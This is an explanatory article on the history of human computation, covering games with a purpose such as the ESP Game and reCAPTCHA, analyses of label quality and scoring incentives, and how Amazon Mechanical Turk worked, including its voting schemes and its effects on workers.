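# Human computation research, from games with a purpose to crowd-powered systems

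## What human computation means

Human computation uses people as components of a computation. Software runs the procedure, passes any step it cannot perform to people, collects their answers and carries on. Computer scientists built a research field on this idea in the 2000s, once the web let a program reach thousands of people at any hour.

Suppose a picture library owns 10,000 photographs and wants to know which show a dog. A program puts each photograph on a web page with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" and two buttons. A stranger looks at the photograph, clicks a button and earns a few cents. The library, which posts the question and pays for the answer, is the *requester*. The stranger is a *worker*, and the question is a *microtask*, a self-contained task that takes seconds or minutes and needs almost no context. Some people did such work full time. Krista Pawloski began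 in 2008 by tagging photographs for several hours a day on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for microtasks, as she described in an October 2026 article for the magazine In These Times, titled *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. She would tag a picture of a cloud with words such as "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere".

Splitting one job of 10,000 photographs into 10,000 questions is called *decomposition*. It loses almost nothing here, because seeing one photograph rarely helps a worker judge another. Workers sometimes make mistakes or click at random to finish faster, so the program shows each photograph to several of them (*redundancy*) and combines their answers (*aggregation*). The simplest method of aggregation is majority vote. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three votes give the right answer with probability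 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, and five votes about 94%. This gain depends on the mistakes being independent. Most people will mislabel a wolf that looks like a husky, for example, so extra votes only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

Many jobs need more than one kind of question. If the library also wants to know the breed, the program may send every photograph with a majority of "yes" votes to a second group of workers. It then sends any photographs they disagree on to someone who knows dogs. A *workflow* is a fixed plan like this one, which specifies who does each subtask, in what order, and how to combine the outputs.

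Splitting a task can remove context that would help the worker. In an example from Silberman's *Designs for a future crowd work market*, a requester wants to get handwritten forms into a database and cuts each scanned form into one image per field. A worker in India types the last name, another in Kenya the first name, and a third in the United States the date of birth, and none of them needs to know that the others exist. The worker in India sees only the last name, so they can't compare an unclear letter with the same handwriting elsewhere on the form.

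People organised calculation in this way long before electronic machines, when "computer" was a job title. *Human Computation* (Law and von Ahn, 2011) gives examples from the three astronomers who worked out the path of Halley's comet in 1758 to the Mathematical Tables Project of 1938, which employed more than 450 people unskilled in mathematics. A mathematician broke the formula into simple sums, and the computers followed a written "computing plan". Sometimes two of them did the same sum separately and a third person compared the results.

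### Three definitions

Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the term its modern sense in a 2005 doctoral thesis, also called *Human Computation*. Quinn and Bederson's survey (2011) quotes the thesis, which defines human computation as a way of "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". Von Ahn meant "processing power" fairly literally. In the abstract of a 2007 talk, again called *Human Computation*, von Ahn compared people's brains to processors in a computer network that share one huge calculation, except that people need an incentive to take part.

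In their book, Law and von Ahn define computation as the mapping of an input to an output by an explicit, finite set of instructions. Human computation is computation that humans carry out, such as multiplying two numbers on request or typing a tag for a picture. Law and von Ahn distinguish modern systems by their "explicit control", meaning that the designers decide what operations the problem needs and in what order, who should get each one, and how to get people to perform it truthfully and well.

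Quinn and Bederson collected existing definitions of human computation, compared them with the work that researchers published under that name, and identified two conditions. The problem must fit the general paradigm of computation, so that computers might someday solve it, and the computational system or process must direct the human participation.

Under all three definitions, the dog question counted as human computation in 2005. The definitions give different results as software improves. Law and von Ahn report that the winning program in a 2010 contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 71.8% accuracy. Software now recognises dogs in ordinary photographs without help, so the dog question no longer counts under the thesis definition, which includes the word "yet". Under the 2011 book's definition, a person who answers it is still computing. Quinn and Bederson require only that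 a machine might be able to do the job one day, and they include jobs that machines already do imperfectly. Their example is translation, which software does when speed and cost matter most and professionals do when quality matters most. Their own system, MonoTrans, offered a middle option between the two.

The definitions also differ on who may direct the computation. The thesis definition does not mention direction. Quinn and Bederson require the system to direct the work, and they support this with an argument they take from Alan Turing, that a computer free to choose its own tasks would no longer be a computer. They cannot mean this too strictly, since workers on Mechanical Turk pick tasks from a list. Their point must be that somebody else has already decided which tasks exist. Law and von Ahn let people not only perform the basic operations but also control the process, by deciding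 what to do next or when to stop, and even write the program, by inventing new operations and putting them in order. If a worker receives a hard question and decides how to divide it among other workers, Law and von Ahn would count that worker as part of the computation, while Quinn and Bederson could do so only if the system still set when and how the dividing happens.

Based on what the accounts share, human computation can be defined as computation in which software directs people to perform steps that it cannot perform well enough itself. A definition limited to steps that software cannot perform at all would exclude translation.

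### Crowdsourcing, contests and Wikipedia

Human computation is most often confused with "crowdsourcing", a word the journalist Jeff Howe introduced in *Wired* in June 2006. *Crowdsourcing and consumer insights* traces the definition to a separate blog post of the same year, in which Howe described an institution taking a function "once performed by employees" and outsourcing it to an undefined, generally large network of people through an open call. Howe came to the subject from outside computer science. Zuckerman (2009), in *Jeff Howe on Crowdsourcing*, recounts that Howe was writing about MySpace in 2005 and became interested in the young followers of a touring music festival, who made and shared web designs, video and animation with one another.

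Quinn and Bederson say that human computation uses people where a computer would otherwise do the work, while crowdsourcing uses members of the public where an employee would otherwise do it. Posting the dog question on an open market is both. A hospital whose program sends doubtful scans to ten radiologists on its own staff is doing human computation without crowdsourcing. Law and von Ahn also allow for a system that assigns its tasks to a closed set of workers hired through résumés and interviews. They treat the open call as one way among others to hand out tasks.

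A design contest is crowdsourcing but not human computation. On the platform 99designs, as Silberman describes the model, many designers submit entries and the client pays only one or a few winners. The open call makes this crowdsourcing, but each designer takes on the whole brief and decides alone how to meet it, while the software does little more than collect files. The process would become human computation if a program took the best logo, sent it to five people to improve, had five others vote on the results, and repeated the cycle until the votes stopped changing. Software would then be directing the steps, even if the people were the same and the logo no better.

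Wikipedia is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about it. Doan, Ramakrishnan and Halevy's *Crowdsourcing systems on the World-Wide Web* lists it with the operating system Linux among its prime examples of crowdsourcing. The paper also notes that work in the area went by many names, including "peer production", which usually means volunteers choosing their own tasks and building something in common. Quinn and Bederson argue that editing Wikipedia is not human computation, though they concede that the distinction is subtle. They write that a perfectly neutral encyclopedia could be seen as a very advanced retrieval system, and its contributors might then count as parts of a machine. But they object that contributors discuss facts and presentation with one another and, most importantly, choose which articles should exist.

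Law and von Ahn treat this as a matter of degree. Wikipedia's editors must follow rules, protocols and standards, so it is under some control, but far less than a system that fixes who processes what and how. This seems the better description because it allows parts of the encyclopedia to differ. If software went through the articles and asked volunteers, one sentence at a time, whether the cited source supports the sentence, that part of Wikipedia would be human computation however the rest was classified.

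### Surveys, sensors and links

Mechanical Turk hosted surveys as well as picture questions. Amazon lists survey participation among the uses of its market, and Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, names surveys first among the kinds of work on offer. A paid online survey is *crowd work*, the general name for paid online tasks that distributed workers do for requesters, but it is usually not human computation. A researcher who asks 500 people how they voted wants to learn about those people, and no better algorithm could supply their answers. Quinn and Bederson allow for such work when they call Mechanical Turk a market for small tasks "computational or not".

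Whether a question belongs to a survey or a computation depends on the requester's purpose, not just the wording. "Is this photograph beautiful?" is a survey question if the requester wants to study taste, but a step in a computation if the requester wants to rank photographs for a search engine. Law and von Ahn include the beauty of images and the mood of music among the perceptual problems that people can help machines with. The purpose also affects how the answers should be combined. A lone dissenting vote is probably noise that the majority should outvote when ranking photographs, but a study of taste would treat it as a finding.

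*Citizen science*, in which members of the public take part in research, also only partly overlaps with human computation. Law and von Ahn exclude projects such as SETI@home, whose volunteers lend idle processors to the search for radio signals from other civilisations, because the people themselves compute nothing. They also exclude projects whose volunteers merely carry a sensor, but a project can qualify if the volunteers actively decide where and when to measure. Examining images clearly qualifies. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared on a sailing trip in early 2007, thousands of online volunteers searched more than 560,000 satellite images for traces of the boat, without success. Quinn and Bederson class that search as human computation motivated by altruism.

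Law and von Ahn's test for people who carry sensors is whether they have a "conscious role" in determining the outcome. Von Ahn's 2007 abstract proposed that people could play computer games and accomplish work without even realising it. A player who labels a picture still has a conscious role, because the player is thinking about the picture, even without knowing how the label will be used.

*Collective intelligence* is the broadest of the neighbouring terms. Quinn and Bederson use the management scholar Thomas Malone's definition, groups of individuals "doing things collectively that seem intelligent", which includes families and armies. Malone also counts PageRank, the Google algorithm that estimates a web page's relevance from the links between pages. Quinn and Bederson say PageRank is not human computation, because nobody at Google directed people to make the links, and some of the links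 may be older than the algorithm. Using software to extract patterns from what people have already done is *data mining*.

The 2011 works contradict each other on whether human computation lies wholly inside collective intelligence. Law and von Ahn say it does. Quinn and Bederson imagine a single translator behind an on-demand, mechanised translation service, which would be human computation without a group, though they knew of no well-developed system like this. In practice the field has been about crowds. Silberman remarks that if human computation as a part of computer science is about one thing in particular, it is crowdsourcing. The field's main conference has both "human computation" and "crowdsourcing" in its name.

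### A short chronology

Beyond image labeling, human computation research is relevant to *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that complex reasoning can be split into small, mostly independent pieces, each done with limited context. Human computation researchers spent two decades splitting work among people who saw little of the whole, and recorded the results.

- 2003: The ESP Game goes online. Its players label images as they play.
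- 2005: Von Ahn completes the thesis *Human Computation*. Late in the year Amazon launches Mechanical Turk.
- 2006: Howe introduces the word "crowdsourcing".
- 2009: Researchers hold the first Human Computation Workshop in Paris on June 28, alongside the data mining conference SIGKDD, as Ipeirotis, Chandrasekar and Bennett recount in *A report on the Human Computation Workshop (HComp 2009)*.
- From 2010: Researchers build *crowd-powered systems*, software that calls on people while it is running in order to serve its user. The name is also the title of a doctoral thesis at MIT by Bernstein (2012), *Crowd-Powered Systems*.
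- 2013: The workshop's successor, the Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing (HCOMP), meets for the first time, with proceedings from AAAI (2013), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the same year eight researchers publish an agenda for complex crowd work.
- 2026: Amazon closes Mechanical Turk on September 30.

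## Games with a purpose

A *game with a purpose* is a game whose players produce useful data as a side effect of playing. The best-known example is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon put on the web on August 9, 2003, to collect labels for images. Image search engines then relied mostly on the text around a picture. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) gives the example of a Google image search for "car" whose first result was a map of Chicago. Programs that analysed the picture itself were also of limited use, and one with a vocabulary of 371 words returned reasonable images for only 80 of them. People could label pictures easily, but the work was dull and paying them was expensive, so von Ahn and Dabbish tried to make it fun.

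### How the ESP Game works

The server starts a batch of games every 30 seconds and pairs the waiting players at random. Both partners see the same image, and they have two and a half minutes to get through 15 images. They don't know who their partner is, can't send messages and can't see each other's guesses. Each keeps entering guesses until both have typed the same word, though not necessarily at the same moment. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", they match on "purse". The word becomes a label for the image, the pair scores points and the next image appears. Matching on all 15 earns a large bonus, and a pair can skip an image if both players press the pass button.

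Players of the ESP Game are told to "think like each other", hence the name, and are never asked to describe the picture. But two strangers who share only an image will find it easiest to match on a word related to it.

Players often match first on a very general word, such as "man" or "picture". To get past these words, the server turns each label into a *taboo word* the next time the image comes up. Players see up to six taboo words and may not type them, their singulars or plurals, or phrases that contain them. The *good label threshold* is the number of pairs that must match on a word before it becomes a label and a taboo word. Von Ahn and Dabbish discuss thresholds from 1 to 40, but the live game used 1. Under the design, an image that pairs keep passing on is retired for several months.

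Someone can play alone because the server can replay another player's guesses from an earlier game with their original timing. A match on the label from the earlier game adds support for that label, and a match on any other word produces a new one.

The obvious way to cheat is for many players to agree, perhaps on a popular website, to type "a" for every image. If there are few such players, random pairing makes it unlikely that two of them will meet. The 30-second start keeps friends from pairing up by logging in together, and the server does not pair players with the same IP address. If a large group did coordinate, the average time to a match would drop sharply. The server could then bring in many recorded partners from honest games, with whom "a" would not produce a match. Von Ahn and Dabbish also describe a stricter defence, in which a word that a pair has matched on becomes taboo for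 the rest of their session. Cheats could then type "one" for the first image and "two" for the second, but with a threshold above 1, a false label would be accepted only if the same image came up in the same position for several cheating pairs.

### The first four months

By December 10, 2003, 13,630 people had played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about 4.3 labels per image. More than 80% of the players came back on another day, and 33 players played over 1,000 games each.

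From these figures von Ahn and Dabbish projected that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label every image in Google's index, then 425 million, in 31 days. The arithmetic is easy to check. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute on average, and 5,000 people make 2,500 pairs:

2,500 × 3.89 × 60 × 24 ≈ 14.0 million labels a day

At that rate, 425 million images would take just over 30 days with one word each, or about six months with six words each.

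The weak point of the projection is the number of players it assumed. Von Ahn and Dabbish argued that 5,000 was modest, since they had counted 107,000 people on Yahoo! Games one weekday afternoon and a typical game on such sites had more than 5,000 players at any time. Their own game collected 1.27 million labels over 123 days, or about 10,300 a day, which fewer than two pairs playing continuously would produce. The projection therefore required play to grow more than a thousandfold. Jain and Parkes (2013) report in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* that by July 2008 the game had attracted at least 200,000 players and collected over 50 million labels. That was a large collection for its time, but after almost five years it was only about an eighth of what the projection allowed for one month.

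### Three templates and a metric

The designers then built games for other problems and, by 2008, had sorted them into three templates. The ESP Game is an *output-agreement* game, in which both players receive the same input and win by producing the same output.

In an *inversion-problem* game, one player receives an input and gives clues, and both players win the round if the other guesses the input. In Peekaboom, a player called Boom sees an image and a word from the ESP Game, such as "dog", while a player called Peek starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks on the image, a small circle around that point appears on Peek's screen, and Peek can guess the word. Boom can mark guesses as "hot" or "cold", and the players swap roles after a correct guess. The clicks show where the dog is in the image. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey, explains that the revealed region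 is probably correct, because Peek guessed the word from it, and that it probably contains the most telling part of the object, because players try to reveal as little as they can. The region may not cover the whole dog, since a few clicks on the head may be enough. Verbosity uses the same template to collect common-sense facts. One player receives a word such as "milk" and gives clues such as "it is white" until the other guesses it.

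*Input-agreement* games reverse the first template. In TagATune, each player hears a sound clip and types descriptions that the partner can read, and both must decide whether they are hearing the same clip. A player who types misleading tags makes the partner's decision harder and so loses points too. Since a blind guess is right half the time, players earn extra points for streaks of correct answers and nothing for a wrong one.

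To compare games, the designers multiplied two quantities. *Throughput* is the number of problems solved per hour of human play, and *average lifetime play* is the total time that an average player ever spends on the game. The product is the *expected contribution* of one player. For the ESP Game they gave a throughput of 233 labels an hour and a lifetime play of 91 minutes:

233 × 91/60 ≈ 353 labels per player

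The figure of 233 labels an hour is twice too high if it means labels per person. It equals 3.89 × 60, and von Ahn and Dabbish state that 3.89 labels a minute is the rate for a pair. The 31-day projection confirms this, because 5,000 people each producing 233 labels an hour would have needed only about 15 days. The rate per player is about 117 an hour, which gives an expected contribution of 177 labels. The totals for July 2008 give about 250 labels per player, which lies between this estimate and the one based on 233 an hour. Play against recorded partners may explain part of the difference, since each match then takes only one person's time. The factor of two hardly matters when ranking two-player games against each other, but it does when comparing the game with a paid worker who labels images alone.

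### Agreement as a test of truth

The designers gave a formal reason to trust matches. Suppose a game includes some inputs with known answers, and each pair of players gets at least half of them right. If the game accepts a new label only after *n* pairs have entered it, the label can be wrong only if all *n* pairs are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is at most (1/2)ⁿ. The label is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 75% for two pairs and about 97% for five.

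Even if all *n* pairs chose the same word independently, they are either all right or all wrong, and the word's reliability depends on which is likelier. If a question has only two possible answers and each pair picks one by tossing its own coin, five pairs that agree still have a 50% chance of being right.

Agreement is more reliable for labels than for coin tosses because there are many wrong labels, and pairs that err are less likely to choose the same one. If each pair enters the one right word with probability 1/2, and otherwise chooses evenly among *k* wrong words, then *n* agreeing pairs are right with probability 1/(1 + k¹⁻ⁿ). This meets the guarantee only when *k* is at least 3. With 100 wrong words, two agreeing pairs are right 99% of the time. The argument fails when many people make the same mistake, either because they have agreed to type "a" or because they all mistake a wolf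 for a husky.

Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels in three ways. They searched for ten labels chosen at random, among them "dog", "stamp" and "smiling", and every image returned made sense for its label. They then asked 15 people who had not played to describe each of 20 images in six words. For every image, these people's words included at least five of the game's six labels, and the game's labels included the three words they used most. Finally, 15 other people looked at the first six labels of each of 20 images. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the image.

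These samples are small, and the images in the second and third tests came from the first 1,023 to collect more than five labels, so they were images that strangers found easy to agree on. The result still seems sound, since even the game's sharpest critics accepted that its labels were correct.

### Labels that a program could predict

In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) questioned whether correct labels were worth collecting. They found that many labels in Google's version of the game, the Google Image Labeler, were redundant. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and 68% of those labelled "clouds" were also labelled "sky". More than a tenth of all taboo words were colours. A player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

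To show how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played without any access to the image. It used only the taboo words on the screen. For each candidate word *t*, it estimated

P(*t* is the next label | taboo words) ∝ P(*t*) × ∏ P(*s* is already present | *t* is the next label)

where the product runs over the taboo words *s*. In other words, it favoured words that were common as labels and that had often followed these taboo words on other images. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and then matched its human partner on "truck".

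Over 205 games and 1,335 images, the program matched its partner on 69% of the images. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word, which implies that it matched on only about one in ten of the images without any. The program therefore needed the words of earlier players, who had seen the image. The finding applies to the second and later labels, because a person still had to look at the image to supply the first.

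A match is also fairly easy to get, because the program entered about four words per image and needed only one of them to appear on its partner's list. Robertson and colleagues therefore also measured how much information each label added, in bits. A label to which the model gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits and a less likely word carries more. They made the same calculation for the words that individual players typed, in the order they typed them.

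| Average information, in bits | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels attached to an image | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Words in one player's own list | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 (5th and later) |

The first row is less damaging than the 81% figure. A first label of 9.2 bits corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 590, and a fifth label of 7.5 bits to roughly 1 in 180. The fifth label therefore carried about four-fifths as much information as the first. The program could find some word to match on but could not reliably predict the label two people would have produced.

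The second row suggests that the game wasted some of the players' effort. Players thought of rarer and more informative words only after the obvious ones, and a round ended at the first match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used only the words that both players typed, because agreement was their check on quality. That rule kept out errors, but it also discarded most of what only one player noticed.

### Changing the points

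Jain and Parkes showed that this behaviour follows from the rules. In their model, every image has a list of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player first chooses an effort level. With low effort, a player thinks only of words from the common end of the list, while with high effort any word on the list may come to mind. Each player then chooses the order in which to type the words. If one player types a shared word in position *i* and the other types it in position *j*, they match at the larger of the two positions. Every match earns the same points and time is short, so players want to match as early as possible.

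Suppose both players have thought of "tree" and "oak", and one of them types "tree" first. They match on the first word if the other player also starts with "tree", but only on the second if the other starts with "oak". Jain and Parkes prove that, for every distribution of word frequencies, low effort with common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Unless all words are equally common, a player who changes strategy alone does worse, and low effort is the best reply even to a partner who makes a high effort. Effort carries no penalty in the model, so the result does not depend on players being lazy.

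They then changed the preferences so that players care only about how rare the matching word is, not about time. Typing rare words first then becomes an equilibrium, and high effort can also be part of one. In English the *k*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*, and for such a distribution, adding a fixed number of points for each step towards a rarer word is enough to support high effort. But low effort remains an equilibrium, with players typing the rarest of their common words first, so a new scoring rule would make better play possible without ensuring it. The model also assumes that every word a player thinks of is relevant, so it can't show whether rewarding rare words would lead players to type irrelevant ones.

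There is also a practical difficulty, because nobody knows which words are relevant to a new image, or which of them are rare, until people have played games with it. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some points immediately and more later, as further games reveal the range of words for that image.

Google had already tried to reward specific labels with scores between 50 and 150 points, but Robertson and colleagues found the differences too weak. When they set their program to play for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word in 95% of cases. They proposed awarding points in proportion to the information in a label, so that "red" would earn little next to "sunset" and "sky" but more next to "face" and "nose". They also suggested a delay before common words count, so that two players could match on "frigate bird" at once but would have to wait ten seconds for "black". Finally,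 they suggested hiding the taboo words and giving no points for matching one, which would push players to begin with less obvious guesses. They left testing these ideas with real players to future work.

Other researchers changed the game itself. *ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) describes KissKissBan (2009), in which a third player has seven seconds to list words that the other two may not use and cannot see. Harris's own game, ClueMeIn, follows the inversion template. Both players see several similar images, and one gives clues until the other picks the right image. If the images all show sailing boats, for example, the clue "boat" doesn't help.

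Harris compared ClueMeIn with a copy of the ESP Game on the same 473 images. Given an image's labels in random order, judges identified the right image 88.7% of the time with ClueMeIn's labels and 68.0% with the ESP labels. This supports the diagnosis, though there were only ten judges. The result also probably overstates the benefit of the new rules, because ClueMeIn had more players (24 against 16) and gave the judges more labels per image (9.5 against 4.4).

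### What became of the games

The Google Image Labeler was online by September 2006, when a post on Search Engine Roundtable called it addictive. In *A fall spring-clean* (2011), Google announced that it would discontinue the game, along with Google Desktop and Google Notebook, but gave no reason specific to the Labeler. Google later reused the name for a page where people could "help us verify our classification of images" by checking labels that software had proposed.

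Early projections left out the cost of making and running the games. Players work for nothing, but *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* warns that designing a fun game, attracting enough players and keeping the game running can be expensive. Researchers who needed labels could instead pay workers on Mechanical Turk, as the builders of the image collection ImageNet did.

Von Ahn's next large project, reCAPTCHA, avoided the problem of attracting players. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, traditionally by asking visitors to type distorted characters. According to *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008), people were already solving more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day. reCAPTCHA replaced the random characters with words from scanned books and newspapers.

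Two text-recognition programs first read each page. If they disagree about a word, or if it isn't in the dictionary, the system sends it to people. A visitor sees this unknown word and a *control word*, whose spelling the system already has, in random order and must type both. Typing the control word correctly suggests that the visitor is human, so the system counts their answer for the unknown word. Each human answer is worth one vote and each program's reading half a vote. The system accepts a spelling with at least 2.5 votes, so two people who agree with each other and with one of the programs are enough. About two-thirds of the words needed only two human answers. The system distorts the word differently for each visitor, which should make it less likely that two people misread it in the same way.

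Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, containing 24,080 words. It made 216 errors, an accuracy of 99.1%, while standard text recognition alone reached 83.5%. Two professionals also transcribed the articles for comparison, and their transcript originally contained 189 errors. They could read whole sentences, whereas reCAPTCHA's visitors saw each word on its own, so the loss of context did little harm here. The software accounts for part of the accuracy, since most words never went to people. If a quarter of all words did, the share that the paper reports for books, the error rate on those words could have been as high as 3.6%. After a year, visitors had deciphered over 440 million words.

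Agreement works better in reCAPTCHA than in the ESP Game because a scanned word normally has one correct reading. Visitors can't finish sooner by agreeing on an easier word. Later answers are meant to confirm the first, so it doesn't matter that they are predictable.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and used it for Google Books and Street View, according to Singapore Management University. reCAPTCHA continues as a security service, without the human computation. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a product that replaces puzzles with silent background checks for most visitors. When AI agents act suspiciously, it can show a QR code to bring in a human. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from data controller to data processor*, in force since April 2026, Google uses customers' data only to provide,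 maintain and secure the service, which appears to rule out also using it for transcription.

Duolingo, the language-learning company that von Ahn founded with the doctoral student Severin Hacker, began with a similar plan. In the Associated Press interview *Duolingo CEO says language app rooted in bigger mission*, von Ahn recalled that the founders first wanted to keep the lessons free by having people "translate stuff without knowing". Learners would practise on real websites and documents, and the company would sell the translations. A post on a Harvard site lists BuzzFeed and CNN as customers, but its author doubted that translation could become a large or lasting source of income. Duolingo soon gave up selling translations and now earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports 64.9 million daily users and quarterly revenue of $309 million.

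Foldit, which von Ahn and colleagues describe as inspired by their work, is a game in which players compete to find the best structure for a protein. Unlike the ESP Game, it gives each player the whole problem, and players don't have to agree with a partner because software scores every shape by its estimated energy. In 2011, Foldit players worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, which specialists had been unable to do for more than a decade. Programs such as AlphaFold have since become much better at predicting structures, and Foldit now focuses more on designing new proteins.

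In Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, volunteers look at telescope images and answer simple questions about a galaxy's shape, such as whether it is smooth or has spiral arms. Astronomers combine many answers for each galaxy. The project isn't a game, and the volunteers know what their answers are for. Astronomers have also used the answers to train software that classifies far more galaxies than people could. In 2024 the project began showing volunteers images from the Euclid space telescope.

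## Mechanical Turk and people as a software service

The games relied on people playing for fun. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005, paid people instead, so programmers no longer had to invent a game to get human judgment.

### The duplicate can openers

As Amazon expanded beyond books at the turn of the millennium, tens of thousands of duplicate product pages appeared on its site. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, engineers tried to write software to remove them and gave up, calling the problem "insurmountable". A person can usually see that two pages sell the same can opener, but Amazon would have needed a huge workforce and a way to coordinate it. Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement" in which a central computer splits a job into subtasks, sends them to people over the internet and collects the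 results.

In one subtask, a worker might look for duplicates among 100 product pages for can openers, which make 4,950 possible pairs. This job is harder to split than a pile of photographs because the pages have to be compared with one another. If two pages for the same can opener end up in different sets, nobody will find the match, so the software has to group likely duplicates before it divides the work. Grouping by product category is probably good enough for can openers, but the method only works where software can already do a rough version of the job.

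Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, decided to sell the system to other companies. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon described it in ACM Queue in 2006. Amazon's own early tasks included settling conflicts in product data from thousands of merchants, choosing the best street photograph of a business, and telling a text-recognition system whether a page of Japanese ran vertically or horizontally. Amazon could need millions of these tasks done one day and quite different work the next, so it couldn't simply adjust its staff to match.

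Barr and Cabrera advised requesters to make every task "self-contained, context-free". The Japanese question qualifies because the answer is visible on the page. "Which photograph best represents this shop?" would not be self-contained if workers had to search for the photographs themselves, so Amazon's software first picked several candidates and showed them together. A self-contained task can be long. One early customer, which sold podcast transcripts, gave each worker a whole episode to keep the context intact.

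### One task from posting to payment

Suppose the picture library from the earlier example brings its 10,000 photographs to Mechanical Turk. Its programmer writes the dog question and sets a price, which can be as low as one cent. Amazon called such a task a *HIT*, for "human intelligence task". The library can also require workers to have a *qualification*, such as passing a French test or having a minimum rate of approved work.

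Before posting anything, the library deposits enough to pay all the workers, plus Amazon's fee, which was 10% in 2006. At five cents an answer and five answers per photograph, the workers' pay comes to $2,500 and the fee to $250.

The library's program then loads the tasks, and Amazon's system returns an identifier for each one. Workers browse the list on the website, accept tasks they like and submit their answers. The system never gives the same worker the same task twice. The program keeps checking for tasks that have received all five answers and collects the answers, which the library approves or rejects individually. Workers earn money only for approved answers. A worker who accepts a task but gives up on it *returns* it, also without pay.

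The deposit protected workers from requesters who had no money, but not from those who rejected good work. Krista Pawloski, the worker who began by tagging photographs in 2008, recalls in In These Times that requesters could refuse to pay "with no repercussions". Amazon kept statistics on both workers and requesters. It let requesters screen workers by their record but, according to Barr and Cabrera, did not release the statistics on requesters.

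### The three-of-five vote

Barr and Cabrera used the dog question themselves to explain quality control. The requester asks for up to five answers and accepts a result as soon as three workers agree. For workers who are right 80% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least three of the five are right is:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

A program that asks one worker at a time and stops at the third matching answer is as accurate as a majority vote of five workers, but needs only about 3.6 answers on average. This cuts the cost by over a quarter but takes longer.

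Shared mistakes, such as taking a wolf for a husky, limit the gain from extra votes. Suppose every worker mislabels the same tenth of the photographs and is right eight times out of nine on the rest. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, but extra votes help much less than they would if all the mistakes were independent.

| Votes per photograph | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one photograph in ten fools everyone |
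|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |

No number of votes can raise the last column above 90%. Barr and Cabrera suggest that disagreement often means a question is ambiguous, which is useful for questions with several possible answers. But the wolves produce five matching votes, so the requester sees nothing wrong.

For work with no single right answer, such as translation, requesters could post a second task in which another worker checked the first worker's output. This also let more people contribute, because many people who can judge a translation from French could not have written it.

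Redundancy also lowered each worker's pay. A requester with 25 cents to spend on a photograph could offer one worker 25 cents or five workers five cents each. In MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006), David Pfeiffer, who developed tools for the service, said requesters offered so little because workers varied widely in ability and it took three to five of them to get a good answer.

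### "Artificial artificial intelligence"

The original Mechanical Turk was an 18th-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside. Amazon extended the joke with the slogan "artificial artificial intelligence", which both Bezos and Cabrera used. It meant that a person was imitating artificial intelligence, which itself imitates people. The software that posted the dog question received a person's answer as if it came from an image-recognition program that did not yet exist.

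Barr and Cabrera wrote that, to the application, the exchange "looks very much like any remote procedure call", in which a program has another computer run a function and uses the result as if it had run the function itself. A programmer could write a function called "contains dog" that takes a photograph and returns "yes" or "no", and the rest of the program would work the same way whether software or a person supplied the answer.

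This removed most of the work of being an employer. A programmer with an idea could test it on 50 photographs for less than $15 without interviewing anyone or signing a contract, and then run it on a million. Barr and Cabrera observed that companies often dropped projects that needed many people because setting up and managing the workforce cost too much. In 2006, as AWS's *We Build Muck, So You Don't Have To* recounts, Bezos presented the service alongside Amazon's rented storage and computers. He promised customers of all three that they could expand or shrink quickly with little money up front. The program could also use people's answers to decide what to ask next, and much of the later research on workflows depended on this.

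A worker differs from a software function in several ways that the programmer can't see in the result. People can decline a task, so one that pays little may sit on the list for days. Two people can answer the same question differently, and one person's answers may change when they are tired. If an image is broken, a function can return an error message, while a worker can guess, or return the task and lose the time already spent on it.

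Lilly Irani, a researcher who studied the platform and organised with its workers, argued that hiding the workers was part of what Amazon was selling. Web forms and program calls, she argued, let requesters think of themselves as builders of innovative technology, when they were also employers who might have to worry about working conditions. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier similarly criticised the platform for turning people into software components, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years*.

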